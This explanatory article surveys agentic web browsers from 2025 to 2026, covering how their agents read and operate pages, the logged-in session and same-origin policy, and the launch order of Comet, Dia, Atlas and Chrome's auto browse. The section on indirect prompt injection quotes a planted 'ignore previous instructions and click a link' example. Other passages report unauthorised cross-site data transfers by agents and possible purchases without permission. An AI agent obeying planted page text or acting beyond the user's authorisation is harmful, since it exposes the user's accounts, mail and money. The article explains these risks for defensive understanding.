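# Agentic web browsers in 2025 and 2026: launch order and prompt-injection defences in Comet, Dia, ChatGPT Atlas and Gemini in Chrome

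## What an agentic browser is and how it carries out a task

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can both read web pages and act on them. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing, moving between pages and submitting forms. Four products mattered most in 2025 and 2026: Comet, from the AI search startup Perplexity; Dia, from the startup The Browser Company; ChatGPT Atlas, from OpenAI; and Google's Chrome, once Google let its Gemini model operate pages. The field is still changing. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, while Google was still extending Chrome's agent to a cheaper subscription in December (McNeal, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, 2026).

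The startup browsers Comet and Dia came out before OpenAI released Atlas and before Google let Gemini act in Chrome. Whether that makes the startups the leaders depends partly on whether a browser that explains a page but can't operate it counts as agentic. How the agents work internally determines whether the later products were any safer.

### Assistants, extensions and remote browsers

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout as an ordinary browser window plus a side panel where the user talks to the agent. Both the user and the agent can operate the pages in the window. A browser assistant, by contrast, is a built-in AI that reads pages and answers questions about them but cannot operate them. According to *Comet*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of AI agents, Perplexity makes this distinction within its own product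 between an Assistant, which explains, and an Agent, which executes.

An agentic extension does the same work as an agentic browser, but runs in a browser the user already has. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the agent is a native feature of the browser or is added separately. The two categories overlap in BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser they examined, which implements its agent as an extension that ships with the browser.

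An agent can also work in a remote browser, which runs on the maker's servers and which the user never browses in. *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI moved from Atlas to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, an extension for Chrome and a remote browser.

| Type | Acts on pages | Where the browser runs | Sign-ins within reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
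| Browser assistant | No | User's machine | Can read signed-in pages that the user shares with it | Gemini's side panel without its acting agent |
| Agentic browser | Yes | User's machine | The user's own | Comet, Atlas, Chrome with its acting agent |
| Extension with an agent | Yes | User's machine, in an existing browser | The user's own | Nanobrowser |
| Agent in a remote browser | Yes | Maker's servers | None, in OpenAI's version at launch | ChatGPT's cloud browser |

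### Booking a flight, step by step

Suppose a user wants a return flight to Lisbon, leaving on 12 March, for under $700. She opens the Gemini panel in Chrome and types in her request. Google calls the agent that carries it out auto browse. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini proposes a plan, she checks that it matches her request, and she clicks a button to start. She does not have to name an airline or a travel site because Gemini chooses which sites to use.

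Chrome then opens a new tab for the agent, and the model needs to know what is on the page. The model is a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so something has to convert the page into a form it can process. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, goes through the options. A screenshot shows the page much as a person sees it. The page's markup, the HTML code behind it, is complete but bloated: in his example a single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a stripped-down description of the page for screen readers, and there the same field shrinks to a heading and a text box with a reference number each. A departure field on a flight site would come out as something like this:

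```
ref=39 textbox "From" required
```

The model writes its next action as text, perhaps `type({ref: 39, text: "Boston"})`. The code around the model, which engineers call the harness, then finds element 39 and types the word. Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that the harness of an agentic browser does this from within the browser, while an outside agent has to drive the browser through automation software. If the model works from a screenshot, it gives the screen position where the harness should click or type.

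The choice of representation affects even simple tasks such as picking a date. In October 2025, Vardanyan tried Atlas on calendar widgets whose day cells were 24 pixels wide. The agent often missed the right day and sometimes kept trying for several minutes. He inferred that Atlas worked from screenshots, though OpenAI had not disclosed its method. Vardanyan founded a company that makes its own browser agent, and the test is old for this field, so it is better evidence of why the representation matters than of what agents can do now. Accessibility trees have gaps too: many sites leave buttons unlabelled, and a tree may not show that a dialog box is covering a button. Vardanyan ended up combining screenshots with accessibility trees.

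Once the harness has filled in the cities and dates and clicked "Search", a new page loads and the cycle starts again. The model receives the list of flights and what Wang and colleagues call the interaction history, which contains the user's instructions and the agent's previous observations and answers. The model picks a fare, the harness clicks it, and the cycle repeats until they reach the passenger details. Products differ in how much they plan between clicks. *GapLeak* (2026) compares DoBrowser, a commercial Chrome extension that appeared to produce one action per page without keeping a plan, with Agent-E, an open-source agent in which a planner splits the task into parts and a second agent carries them out. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome has a planning model that uses the content of the page to decide on each next action.

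Chrome's agent should stop at the payment page. Google says Gemini may ask the user to take over for financial transactions, accepting terms of service and creating an account. For other steps, such as sending a message or submitting a web form, it is meant to ask for confirmation. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* describes the same stopping point for flight bookings in Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse. Spark compares options, begins the booking and hands control back before payment.

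Comet apparently had no such approval step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gave it the highest autonomy rating of any agent it covered, because Comet acted on its own once the user had started it, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent paused for approval of sensitive operations. The rating rests partly on trial use in which the reviewers saw no requests for approval, which doesn't prove that Comet never made them. The user could still stop Comet at any moment.

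### What runs where

In this arrangement, the browser runs on the user's machine and the model runs on remote servers. Google describes auto browse as working across the user's open tabs, and 9to5Google (2026) reports that the actions happen on the device, with a model in the cloud. Lee and colleagues traced how open-source products handle a request. The panel passes the user's request to a background process, which is separate from the processes that display web pages. The background process sends a query to the model's servers, receives the answer and carries out the operations in it. They chose open-source browsers because closed ones are much harder to analyse, so the internal design of Comet or Atlas could differ in detail.

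Page content therefore routinely leaves the user's machine. Jacobs reported in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that Chrome streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers, and that Google may log page content to the user's account for a time, depending on the privacy settings. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Comet's requests appear to websites to come from the user's own residential internet address, and the index's reviewers found no documented way for a site to recognise the agent. The index notes that Amazon threatened legal action over this.

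The local half is usually Chromium, the open-source engine behind Chrome. Atlas used it, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025), and so do Comet and Dia. Chromium already displays pages, keeps sites separate from one another and supports extensions. A new company would need years to write that code, but Chromium's licence lets anyone reuse it, so developers mainly have to build the agent and the interface. A shared base probably also makes it easier to win over Chrome's users. OpenAI, for example, added a way to import site data, including cookies, from Chrome into Atlas.

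### The logged-in session

Websites use cookies to remember who someone is. When a user signs in to her airline account, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The site then treats any request that carries the cookie as coming from her. A browser that holds such sign-ins is in a logged-in session, and anything that acts in that session acts as the user.

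Access to her session provides most of the convenience in booking the flight. The agent finds her saved passport details and loyalty number, and can look up the conference dates in her mailbox. Without the session, it could still usefully search the public web for her, but it couldn't book anything.

The same access makes mistakes more harmful. Trail of Bits, a security firm, points out in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that a built-in agent gets the same access to data and credentials as the browser, so anyone who takes control of the agent can reach every service the browser can. Keeping passwords away from the model helps only a little. Parker writes that Chrome's model has no direct access to stored passwords, and Chrome asks the user before its password manager signs in to a site. But once the user is signed in, an agent needs no password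 to read their mail. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in a statement included in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* that even fairly savvy users should not trust these agents in a browser that holds their credentials.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

Ordinary browsers have long separated a user's sites by origin. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port number in a page's address. Two pages in different folders of one site share an origin, but changing http to https, dropping the "www" or using another port creates a different one. The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin reading or controlling content from another.

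Suppose a user has a shop open in one tab and her mailbox in another, and a script on the shop's page sends a request to the mail site. As PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains, the relevant cookies can travel with that request, so the mail server would return her messages as if she had made the request herself. The browser compares the origins, (https, shop.example, 443) and (https, mail.example, 443), finds that they differ, and stops the script from reading the response, even though both sites are open in the same browser under the same person's sign-ins.

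The same-origin policy restricts scripts on the shop's page, but it doesn't stop an agent from carrying text between sites. Suppose the user asks the agent to look up an order number in her mail and enter it on the shop's site. The agent reads the mailbox, keeps the text in its interaction history, and then types into the shop's page. The policy doesn't prevent it from typing more than the order number. Wang and colleagues argue that a person who copies text between sites by hand knows about the transfer and has authorised it, but that this may no longer hold with an agent. Unauthorised transfers can happen even without an attacker. In one of their scenarios, a page embeds a second page from another origin, the user asks for a summary in a text box on the first page, and the agent summarises everything it can see, including private content. They tested five agentic browsers and found unauthorised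 transfers with and without an attack.

Part of the trouble comes from how the model receives the page. Iqbal observes that once the harness turns a page into one text or one image, an advertiser's banner and the site's own checkout button arrive together, and the model cannot reliably tell whose content is whose. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven agentic browsers and found that their makers differ widely on what the agent may access.

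### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which the agent treats text or images in the content it reads as instructions. Instead of talking to the agent, the attacker leaves a sentence where the agent will come across it, such as in a product review, an email or an invisible part of a page. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to post a short reply under a bug report that contains a line telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and click a link. If the agent clicks, it does so in the user's session. Parker called this the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned at launch that its safeguards would not stop every such attack.

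### Borderline cases

A sidebar that can only summarise is a browser assistant, not an agentic browser. Lee and colleagues use a broader definition, and their study includes Vibe, a browser whose listed purpose is summarising tabs, and several similar extensions. That definition suits their study of how such software separates its processes, but using it to establish launch order would mean crediting a company with an agent before its product could click anything. Chrome has both kinds of feature, and Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* lists the side panel, for summaries and drafts, separately from auto browse. The classification depends on what the software can do, not on what the user asks it to do. Comet is still an agentic browser when someone asks it for a summary, because an attacker's text on the page may contain instructions to do more.

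An agent that fills in a form but leaves the last click to the user still counts as agentic. Jacobs reported that auto browse completes order forms but stops before the final checkout. By then the agent has chosen the sites, moved between them and entered personal details, which a page's own scripts can often read before anyone presses "Submit". The agent also may not always stop. Google lists a purchase without the user's permission among the mistakes that Gemini might make, and Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before consequential actions.

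Atlas had a logged-out mode for its agent, which OpenAI offered to limit access to sensitive data and the risk of the agent acting as the user. Atlas was still an agentic browser in that mode because the built-in agent could operate pages in the browser on the user's machine, though it lacked the signed-in session that makes the agent most useful and most dangerous. ChatGPT's cloud browser also works without sign-ins, but it falls outside the definition because it runs remotely and the user does her own browsing elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent can find flights that match the user's dates, but the task stops when a site requires a login or a payment.

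## When each browser launched and when it could first act

The Browser Company released Dia on 11 June 2025, but it could not operate web pages at launch. Perplexity's Comet, released on 9 July, was the first of the four that could. Google opened Gemini in Chrome to US users a month before OpenAI released Atlas, which could act from its first day. Gemini in Chrome could not act until January 2026.

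| Date | Release | Who could use it | Could it operate pages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Dia, invite-only beta | Users of Arc, the company's earlier browser | No |
| 9 July 2025 | Comet | Subscribers at $200 a month and some people from a waitlist | Yes |
| 18 September 2025 | Gemini in Chrome, without a subscription | US desktop users with Chrome set to English | No |
| 2 October 2025 | Comet, free | Anyone, worldwide | Probably, with limits on free use |
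| October 2025 | Dia 1.1.0 | Dia users | Could fill in forms |
| 21 October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | Mac users worldwide | Yes, on the Plus, Pro and Business plans |
| 28 January 2026 | Auto browse in Chrome | US subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra | Yes |

### Dia as a borderline case

The Browser Company's *Letter to Arc members 2025*, published in May 2025, explained that the company had stopped developing Arc and started over with Dia because most people found Arc too different from the browser they knew. Only 5.52% of Arc's daily users regularly used more than one Space, one of the features that set Arc apart, whereas 40% of Dia's daily users chatted with their tabs. Dia was then in an early test with students, and Arc members were to get it next.

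Dia reached private beta testers on 11 June. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products, described a browser whose home page was a chat window. Users could add open tabs to a conversation and define "skills", which were custom instructions for jobs such as writing or coding. Engadget's *The Browser Company’s new AI browser rolls out to private beta testers* lists similar abilities: Dia could search the web, compare sites, answer questions about a page and draft a document in that page's tone. Dia did not yet fill in forms or click buttons, so at launch it was a browser assistant rather than an agent.

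The Browser Company's release notes from the following months don't change that classification. *What's New in Dia v0.43.0* announced that Dia could read more from Google Calendar, including attendee lists and video links. *What's New in Dia v0.48.0* announced that every query now used OpenAI's GPT-5 model and that skills were easier to call up. Neither lists a feature that operates a web page. The company also began selling a $20 monthly subscription, on 6 August according to press reports cited in the encyclopedia entry *Dia (web browser)*.

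The change came with version 1.1.0, which *Dia Browser launches Google Calendar, Gmail, and Autofill features* (Fla, 2025) dates to October 2025. According to The Browser Company's *What's New in Dia v1.1.0*, the release added three tools. One searched the user's Gmail and could start a reply. Another looked for times when colleagues were free and prepared a calendar invitation. The third, Autofill, filled in web forms. The user typed "@Autofill" into the chat, and Dia entered details such as a name, job title, company description or short biography.

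The first two tools work with the user's accounts from the chat. Autofill comes closer to the definition of an agentic browser because it types into a web page, but the user has already found the page, and the release notes do not describe Dia moving to another page or submitting the form. Ordinary browsers have filled in forms for years. In *The new era of browsing*, Google's announcement of auto browse, Tabriz contrasts the old autofill for addresses and card numbers with the new "agentic action". Dia's version does more than the old autofill because a language model can supply a description or a biography, but it does much less than a browser that can book a flight.

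Dia was therefore a browser assistant until October 2025 and has been a borderline case since. The press used the term "agentic" more loosely. BGR's *AI Agentic Browser Dia Is Now Available To Download* reported that Dia had opened to all Mac users and called it agentic in the title, though the features it described were chat, custom skills, memory and help with documents and email.

Dia did not turn into a page-clicking agent later either. Releasebot's *dia Release Notes* (2026) collects the company's updates from July to October 2026. The updates connect Dia to Outlook, Teams, Figma and Zoom, and some mention improvements to its "agent systems", but none describes an agent that works its way through web pages. This fits a prediction in the letter of May 2025 that web pages would increasingly become "tool calls", meaning requests that a model sends to a service's software without operating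 the page a person would see. A browser built that way can do things in a user's accounts without clicking buttons.

### Comet

Perplexity announced Comet at the end of February 2025 without a release date, according to heise online's *Perplexity's own browser "Comet" with integrated AI agents now available*. It released the browser for macOS and Windows on 9 July. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports that Comet went to subscribers of Perplexity's $200-a-month Max plan and a limited group from the waitlist. Those users could invite others, but heise online doubted that a product at this price would have even hundreds of thousands of users at first.

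There is good evidence that Comet could act on launch day. 9to5Mac described a sidebar assistant that could summarise pages, answer questions, book hotels, send emails and buy products. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025) likewise reported that the assistant automated a wide range of browser tasks. One week after launch, IBM staff writer Nicoud described having Comet do both tasks named in the title of *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*. This account shows that the feature had reached customers, but not how often it failed.

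Perplexity made Comet free worldwide on 2 October, 85 days after the launch. The company put the gap at 84 days in its own post, reproduced in Neowin's *Perplexity's controversial Comet AI browser is now free to download*. Users had previously needed the $200 subscription, according to Abdullahi (2025) in *Perplexity Throws Open the Doors to Its Comet AI Browser*.

Accounts differ on whether the free version could act. ETCentric's *Perplexity Comet Browser Free Globally and Coming to Mobile* (2025) reports that free users received the Comet Assistant, and paying subscribers also received a Background Assistant that could run several multi-step tasks at once. If the free assistant was the same sidebar 9to5Mac described in July, it could operate pages. The AI Agent Index, however, lists access to "agentic mode" under the $20 Pro plan and higher usage limits under the $200 plan. Perplexity may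 have given free users a small allowance of actions and sold the rest, which would fit Neowin's report that free use came with restrictions. Free users could probably have Comet act from the date anyone could install it, but only the installation date is firm.

Perplexity later brought Comet to phones, releasing the Android version on 20 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). At the time, the company expected the iPhone version "any day now".

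### Gemini in Chrome and Atlas

On 18 September 2025, Google began releasing Gemini in Chrome to all Mac and Windows users in the United States whose browser was set to English. Gemini could explain a page, compare information across tabs and work with Google services such as Calendar and Maps, but it could not operate web pages. Torres (2025), in *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features*, promised that ability "in the coming months" for tasks such as booking a haircut and ordering the weekly groceries. Torres also promised a button for changing a compromised password on supported sites. This would involve acting on a site, but only for one fixed task.

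Some coverage conflated the features Google had released with those it had promised. In *Google Chrome's Free AI Agent Launches in US*, Datamation compared the free Gemini panel with OpenAI's $20-a-month agent as though the two did similar work. Later in the article, it reported that the agentic features would arrive in the coming months, as Google had announced. The product Google made free in September was a browser assistant that had previously required a subscription.

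On the day Comet launched, Reuters reported that OpenAI was weeks away from releasing a browser, as 9to5Mac noted. But Atlas did not appear until 21 October, 104 days later, and it launched only on macOS. It was available to users on OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and in beta to Business customers. Large organisations and schools could use it if their administrators enabled it.

Agent mode, OpenAI's name for the acting agent, was available in preview to Plus, Pro and Business users. Free users could install Atlas on the first day and ask ChatGPT about a page, but could not have it click anything. In OpenAI's example, a user planning a dinner party supplies a recipe, and the agent finds a grocery store, puts the ingredients in a cart and orders them. ChatGPT could offer to start opening tabs and clicking, or the user could press a button to begin. OpenAI already had an agent that did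 such work outside the user's browser, and Atlas brought it into the browser.

Atlas and Comet each launched with their agent on the same day. Chrome's agent arrived 132 days after the September rollout.

### Auto browse

Google's announcement of auto browse is undated, but other publications date it to 28 January 2026. Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026) appeared that afternoon and reported that the preview was starting the same day for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) gives the same timing and adds that Google limited how many agentic actions a subscriber could take each day.

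The date marks the start of a gradual release. According to a notice for workplace administrators (Google, 2026), a related rollout of Gemini in Chrome also began on 28 January, and the feature might take more than 15 days to appear. Some subscribers may therefore have waited until February for auto browse too.

By then the feature could do much more than fill in a form. In one of Google's examples, the user gives Gemini a photo of a party and asks it to find similar supplies on Etsy and add no more than $75 worth to a cart. In another, the agent compares a hotel's prices on two July weekends, checks flights for the same dates on Expedia and names the cheaper weekend. Tabriz writes that testers had also used it to collect tax documents, file expense reports and get quotes from plumbers.

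Google released auto browse 203 days after Comet and 99 days after Atlas. It was available on Windows, macOS and Chromebook Plus laptops, while Atlas had launched only on macOS. However, Google limited auto browse to one country, whereas OpenAI had offered agent mode worldwide from the start.

### Forerunners

Agents that could click and type existed before any of these browsers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released a tool for controlling a whole computer in October 2024. On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that scrolled, clicked and typed in a remote browser, to US subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. The newsletter Understanding AI also counts Manus, which a Chinese startup released in March. After a week of using all three products, the newsletter judged that none was ready for real use, because they were slow and made many mistakes.

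ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator on 17 July 2025, eight days after Comet launched. OpenAI made it available to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers and let users take over the remote browser at any point. On the Plus plan, it cost far less than Comet, which still required the $200 plan or an invitation. But its remote browser did not start with the sign-ins held in the user's own browser.

Google announced the forerunner of its Chrome agent, a research prototype called Project Mariner, on 11 December 2024. The first version was a Chrome extension that could type, scroll and click in the active tab, and only a small group of testers had it. In May 2025, Google offered US subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, a version that ran on remote machines. Google was therefore selling an agent that could act before Perplexity was, but it did not build one into Chrome itself until more than 13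 months after announcing Mariner.

Claude for Chrome, an agentic extension, comes closest to the agentic browsers. According to release notes from Anthropic (2025), the company launched it on 26 August 2025 for 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and extended it to 10,000 on 16 September. It could read pages, click and navigate, and the September version could keep working on a task while the user looked at another tab. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) show that it opened to all paid plans, as a beta, on 18 December. The pilot therefore began 56 days before Atlas launched, and access for all paid plans followed 58 days after that launch.

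Microsoft and Opera were also building agents in 2025. When the software company Atlassian agreed to buy The Browser Company that year, *Atlassian Acquires Developer of the Arc and Dia Web Browsers* described Copilot Mode in Microsoft's Edge as recently introduced and Opera's agentic browser, Neon, as still in the works. A reviewer in *What Dia Says About the AI-Powered Future of Web Browsing* found that Comet could control Google Maps, while Edge only "tried to" build a price tracker from several sites. Microsoft now documents an Edge agent that can buy items, book reservations and send emails, with requests for the user's attention along the way. Copilot Mode arrived at about the same time as Comet, but the reviewer's failed attempt makes it a weak candidate for the first working agent in a user's own browser.

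### Four meanings of "first"

The ranking below covers the makers of the four browsers and counts their earlier agents wherever the meaning allows it.

| Meaning of "first" | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th or unranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To demonstrate an AI that browses for the user | The Browser Company, early 2024 (prototype) | Google, 11 December 2024 | OpenAI, 23 January 2025 | Perplexity, 9 July 2025 |
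| To release an acting agent to any paying user | OpenAI, 23 January 2025 | Google, May 2025 | Perplexity, 9 July 2025 | The Browser Company, October 2025, if Autofill counts |
| To offer an acting browser free to everyone | Perplexity, 2 October 2025 (probably, with limits) | None | None | OpenAI and Google charged for acting at launch; The Browser Company had no full agent |
| To act in the user's own logged-in session | Perplexity, 9 July 2025 | OpenAI, 21 October 2025 | Google, 28 January 2026 | The Browser Company, October 2025, if Autofill counts |

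The Browser Company ranks first by demonstration date only because of Arc Explore, a prototype it showed at the end of a video about bringing AI to Arc. In its May 2025 letter, the company wrote that the idea behind the prototype was roughly where Dia and many other AI products were heading. This is weak evidence because the company is describing its own foresight, and a video can show things that no user could do. Excluding Arc Explore would put Google first, 43 days ahead of OpenAI, and leave Perplexity last.

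OpenAI's Operator was the first paid release, 167 days before Comet. Google's remote version of Mariner came out about seven weeks before Comet, so both large companies were ahead of both startups by this measure. But Perplexity was the first to release an agent that works in the browser holding the user's own sign-ins, 104 days before OpenAI and 203 days before Google. Anthropic would come second here if its pilot of 1,000 people counted as a release. Google could be considered first if Mariner's test with a small group counted, because that early extension ran in the testers' own copies of Chrome.

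The ranking by free access depends on whether the browser has to operate pages. If a panel that only reads them is enough, Google was first, with a rollout on 18 September, 14 days before Comet's free release, although Google's rollout covered one country and Comet's release was worldwide. If the browser has to operate pages, Comet's free release is the only launch in the table that qualifies, provided that free users could have Comet act for them.

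Dia comes first only by launch date, 28 days ahead of Comet, 132 ahead of Atlas and 231 ahead of auto browse. Even if filling in a form counts as acting, Dia's position in the fourth row is uncertain, because the evidence gives only a month for version 1.1.0 and Atlas came out that same month.

In the 104 days before Atlas launched, Comet was the main product that let an agent act in paying customers' logged-in sessions, apart from Anthropic's pilot and Microsoft's early attempts in Edge. Perplexity, its maker, was the first of the four companies to face the security problems this created.

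## Whether the startups led the laboratories

The argument that the startups led OpenAI and Google depends on four claims: Perplexity and The Browser Company released their browsers first, OpenAI and Google later released the same kind of product, the ability to operate web pages was the startups' own, and their example changed what the two larger companies did. The release dates support the first claim, but the other three are open to dispute. Without them, the dates show only that the startups released their browsers earlier.

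People also mean different things by "leading". A company can lead by building a model that can look at a page and choose the right click, by packaging that ability as a product people can install, or by having the most users. Perplexity has a good claim to have led on packaging for part of 2025. But OpenAI and Google had both built agents that could act on web pages before Dia or Comet came out, and most people who used a browser used Google's.

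### Whether they released the same kind of product

Comet could act in a user's logged-in session months before Atlas or Chrome's auto browse, but Dia launched as a browser assistant that could not act on pages. The Verge described Dia's central feature as a chat tool that could look at every website the user visited and reach every site where the user was logged in. Dia therefore had much of an agentic browser's access to private pages.

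The press tended to group the two startups' browsers together. Sriram, in *Atlassian bets on AI browsers with $610 million deal*, described startups and established companies racing to add agentic features, and named Comet as one of Dia's main competitors. Both browsers put a chat panel beside the page and competed for people willing to leave Chrome. Counting any browser with a panel that reads pages would include Dia, but it would also make the startups' lead over Google much shorter. A review of Dia in Android Authority said Chrome was getting nearly identical AI tools, and the reviewer preferred Chrome's small floating window to Dia's full-length side panel. Google opened Chrome's assistant to US users without a subscription 99 days after Dia's beta began, and paying subscribers had it before then.

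The objection to saying that Comet led the laboratories is that OpenAI had been selling a similar product, Operator, since January 2025. Domus' *What are AI browsers, making "old" browsers useless*, published in July 2025, treated the two as working in similar ways.

Comet differed from Operator mainly by working in the user's logged-in session. Domus saw this as Comet's main attraction, because one assistant could work across email, maps, social networks and ordinary browsing. Comet users could therefore ask for things that Operator users could not, at least without first signing in to each site by hand.

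This difference may not have required skills that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI had the agent, and anyone could build on Chromium for free. Putting an agent into a logged-in session was partly a decision about how much risk to accept, and Perplexity was willing to take that risk sooner.

### Whose models Comet and Dia ran on

The Browser Company designed Dia's interface but depended on OpenAI, which would soon release Atlas, for the model that answered users' questions. From version 0.48.0, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled every query.

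It is harder to tell which models drive Comet's agent. The AI Agent Index lists its model as "unsure" and its components as closed source. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described how the agent works in its opinion in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes. According to the court, when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. This account does not settle whose model writes those instructions, because the model sits behind Perplexity's servers, where users cannot see it.

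Perplexity resells other companies' models. Its help page, *What advanced AI models are included in my subscription*, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the list covers subscriptions in general and does not link any of these models to Comet's agent. Particle's *Perplexity Launches 'Computer,' a Multi-Model Agent for End-to-End Work* reports that Computer, a later Perplexity agent for long-running projects, used Claude Opus 4.6 for its core reasoning and sent other work to models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. This is weak evidence about Comet, because Particle is a news aggregator and Computer is a different product. Comet's agent probably relied on outside models for at least some of its work, but the evidence is circumstantial.

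In the startups' defence, a model alone can't operate a browser. Perplexity had to build a loop that sent screenshots to a model and returned instructions to the browser, and make it work in a browser that people would also use for ordinary browsing. That took substantial engineering work, and Perplexity released the result to customers before OpenAI or Google released anything equivalent.

Even so, the startups got much of their underlying technology from competitors. In *AI startups believe Google's Chrome is vulnerable* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), a Google spokesperson welcomed the new browsers and pointed out that Google makes Chromium freely available. Google thus provided the browser engine for all four products, and later one of the models that Perplexity sold to subscribers. OpenAI provided Dia's model and then competed with Dia.

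This weakens the claim that the ability was the startups' own, though a company can still lead by building a new product from parts made elsewhere. The Browser Company can claim Dia's interface and its use of open tabs as context. Perplexity can claim the same things for Comet, along with the acting loop, but probably not all of the intelligence used to choose the clicks.

### Whether Comet changed the laboratories' plans

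OpenAI's browser was already well advanced when Comet came out. *OpenAI to release web browser in challenge to Google Chrome* (Cai, Hu and Tong, 2025), published the day Comet launched, cited three people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI planned to release its browser within weeks. Two days later, *OpenAI Is Reportedly Launching AI Browser to Rival Chrome* (Jackson, 2025) reported that OpenAI intended to build Operator into it. Work on a browser that close to release must have begun before Comet launched, so the launch can't have been OpenAI's reason for starting.

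OpenAI also had its own reasons to build a browser. Cai and colleagues reported that a browser would give it more direct access to user data, which they called a cornerstone of Google's success. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI preparing to launch browser with a chat like interface* linked the project to OpenAI's failed attempt to get search data from Google through a partnership. OpenAI did not need Perplexity's example to see the value of browsers. Several months before the July reports, it had said it would be interested in buying Chrome, the world's most popular browser, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI set to release Chromium-based browser built around AI agent* (2025).

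Comet may still have had some influence on Atlas. Perplexity announced Comet at the end of February 2025, more than four months before launching it, so OpenAI could have been reacting to the announcement. OpenAI also took much longer to launch Atlas than the reported few weeks, and its staff had 104 days to see how people used Comet and probably paid attention. But the central feature, an agent built into the browser, was already in the plans that Jackson described in July. Comet could have affected details such as the layout of the panel or which subscribers got the agent, but the reports on OpenAI's plans do not mention any such effect.

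A shared motive explains the timing at least as well as imitation does. Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin*, published in June 2025 before Comet came out, argued that search and browsers are closely linked. It said Google had built Chrome because people see their search results in a browser, and that a new generation of companies was reaching the same conclusion. The article also quoted the "tool calls" prediction of Josh Miller, The Browser Company's chief executive. Miller was early in making that argument publicly, which gives his company some claim to have led on ideas. But Perplexity and OpenAI had their own search products, so they had reason to want a browser whether or not they had read him.

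Google is harder to judge because it had a working prototype, Project Mariner, by December 2024 but did not let Gemini act inside Chrome until January 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in July 2025 that experts thought Google's slowness on AI had left an opening for startups. If Google was slow because it couldn't build the product, the startups were ahead in ability. There are at least three other explanations for the delay.

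One possible reason Google waited is the size of Chrome's user base, which Quiroz-Gutierrez put at more than 3 billion people, about 68% of the market. An error that affects one user in 10,000 would affect 300,000 people, which may have been more than Comet's entire initial audience. Waiting also carried little risk for Google, since few Chrome users were likely to change browsers in the meantime.

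Another possible explanation for Google's delay is the US antitrust case over its dominance in search. In July 2025, a forced sale of Chrome was among the possible remedies, and Ari Paparo, a former director of product management at Google, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the uncertainty could give competitors a "window of opportunity". Google might well have hesitated to tie its AI more closely to a browser that a court could order it to sell. This would explain the first half of the delay better than the second. If Google had been worried mainly about appearances in court, it would have had reason to hold back the Gemini panel too, but it dropped the panel's subscription requirement in September and then waited until January to release auto browse.

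Security review would explain that second wait. Google published Parker's description of Chrome's defences for agents in 2025, before auto browse was available, so it was working on the problem during those months. The cost of running the model may also have mattered, which would help explain why Google charged for auto browse and capped its daily use. The dates fit all of these explanations but do not show how much weight Google gave to each.

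If security was a large part of the delay, the launch order partly reflects which companies were willing to ship first, which makes it a poor measure of technical skill. Perplexity still deserves some credit for shipping early, because customers could use Comet while Google's agent was unavailable in Chrome.

The dates would also support a claim that the laboratories influenced the startups. Perplexity stopped requiring users to pay $200 for Comet two weeks after Google began offering its Gemini panel without a subscription. But Perplexity may have already been planning that change, just as Google may have already been planning auto browse.

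### Comet's users and Perplexity's figures

Keeping users is a separate measure of leadership, and the startups began at a large disadvantage. Steve Jang, whose firm was an early investor in Perplexity, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that startups always manage to take market share from established platforms. Paparo was more doubtful because Google already had search, AI and a browser, and he asked what a browser from Perplexity or OpenAI would do ten times better.

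Perplexity tried to widen Comet's audience quickly by making it free and releasing it on Android. Amazon's lawsuit now includes claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads, so an iPhone version apparently followed.

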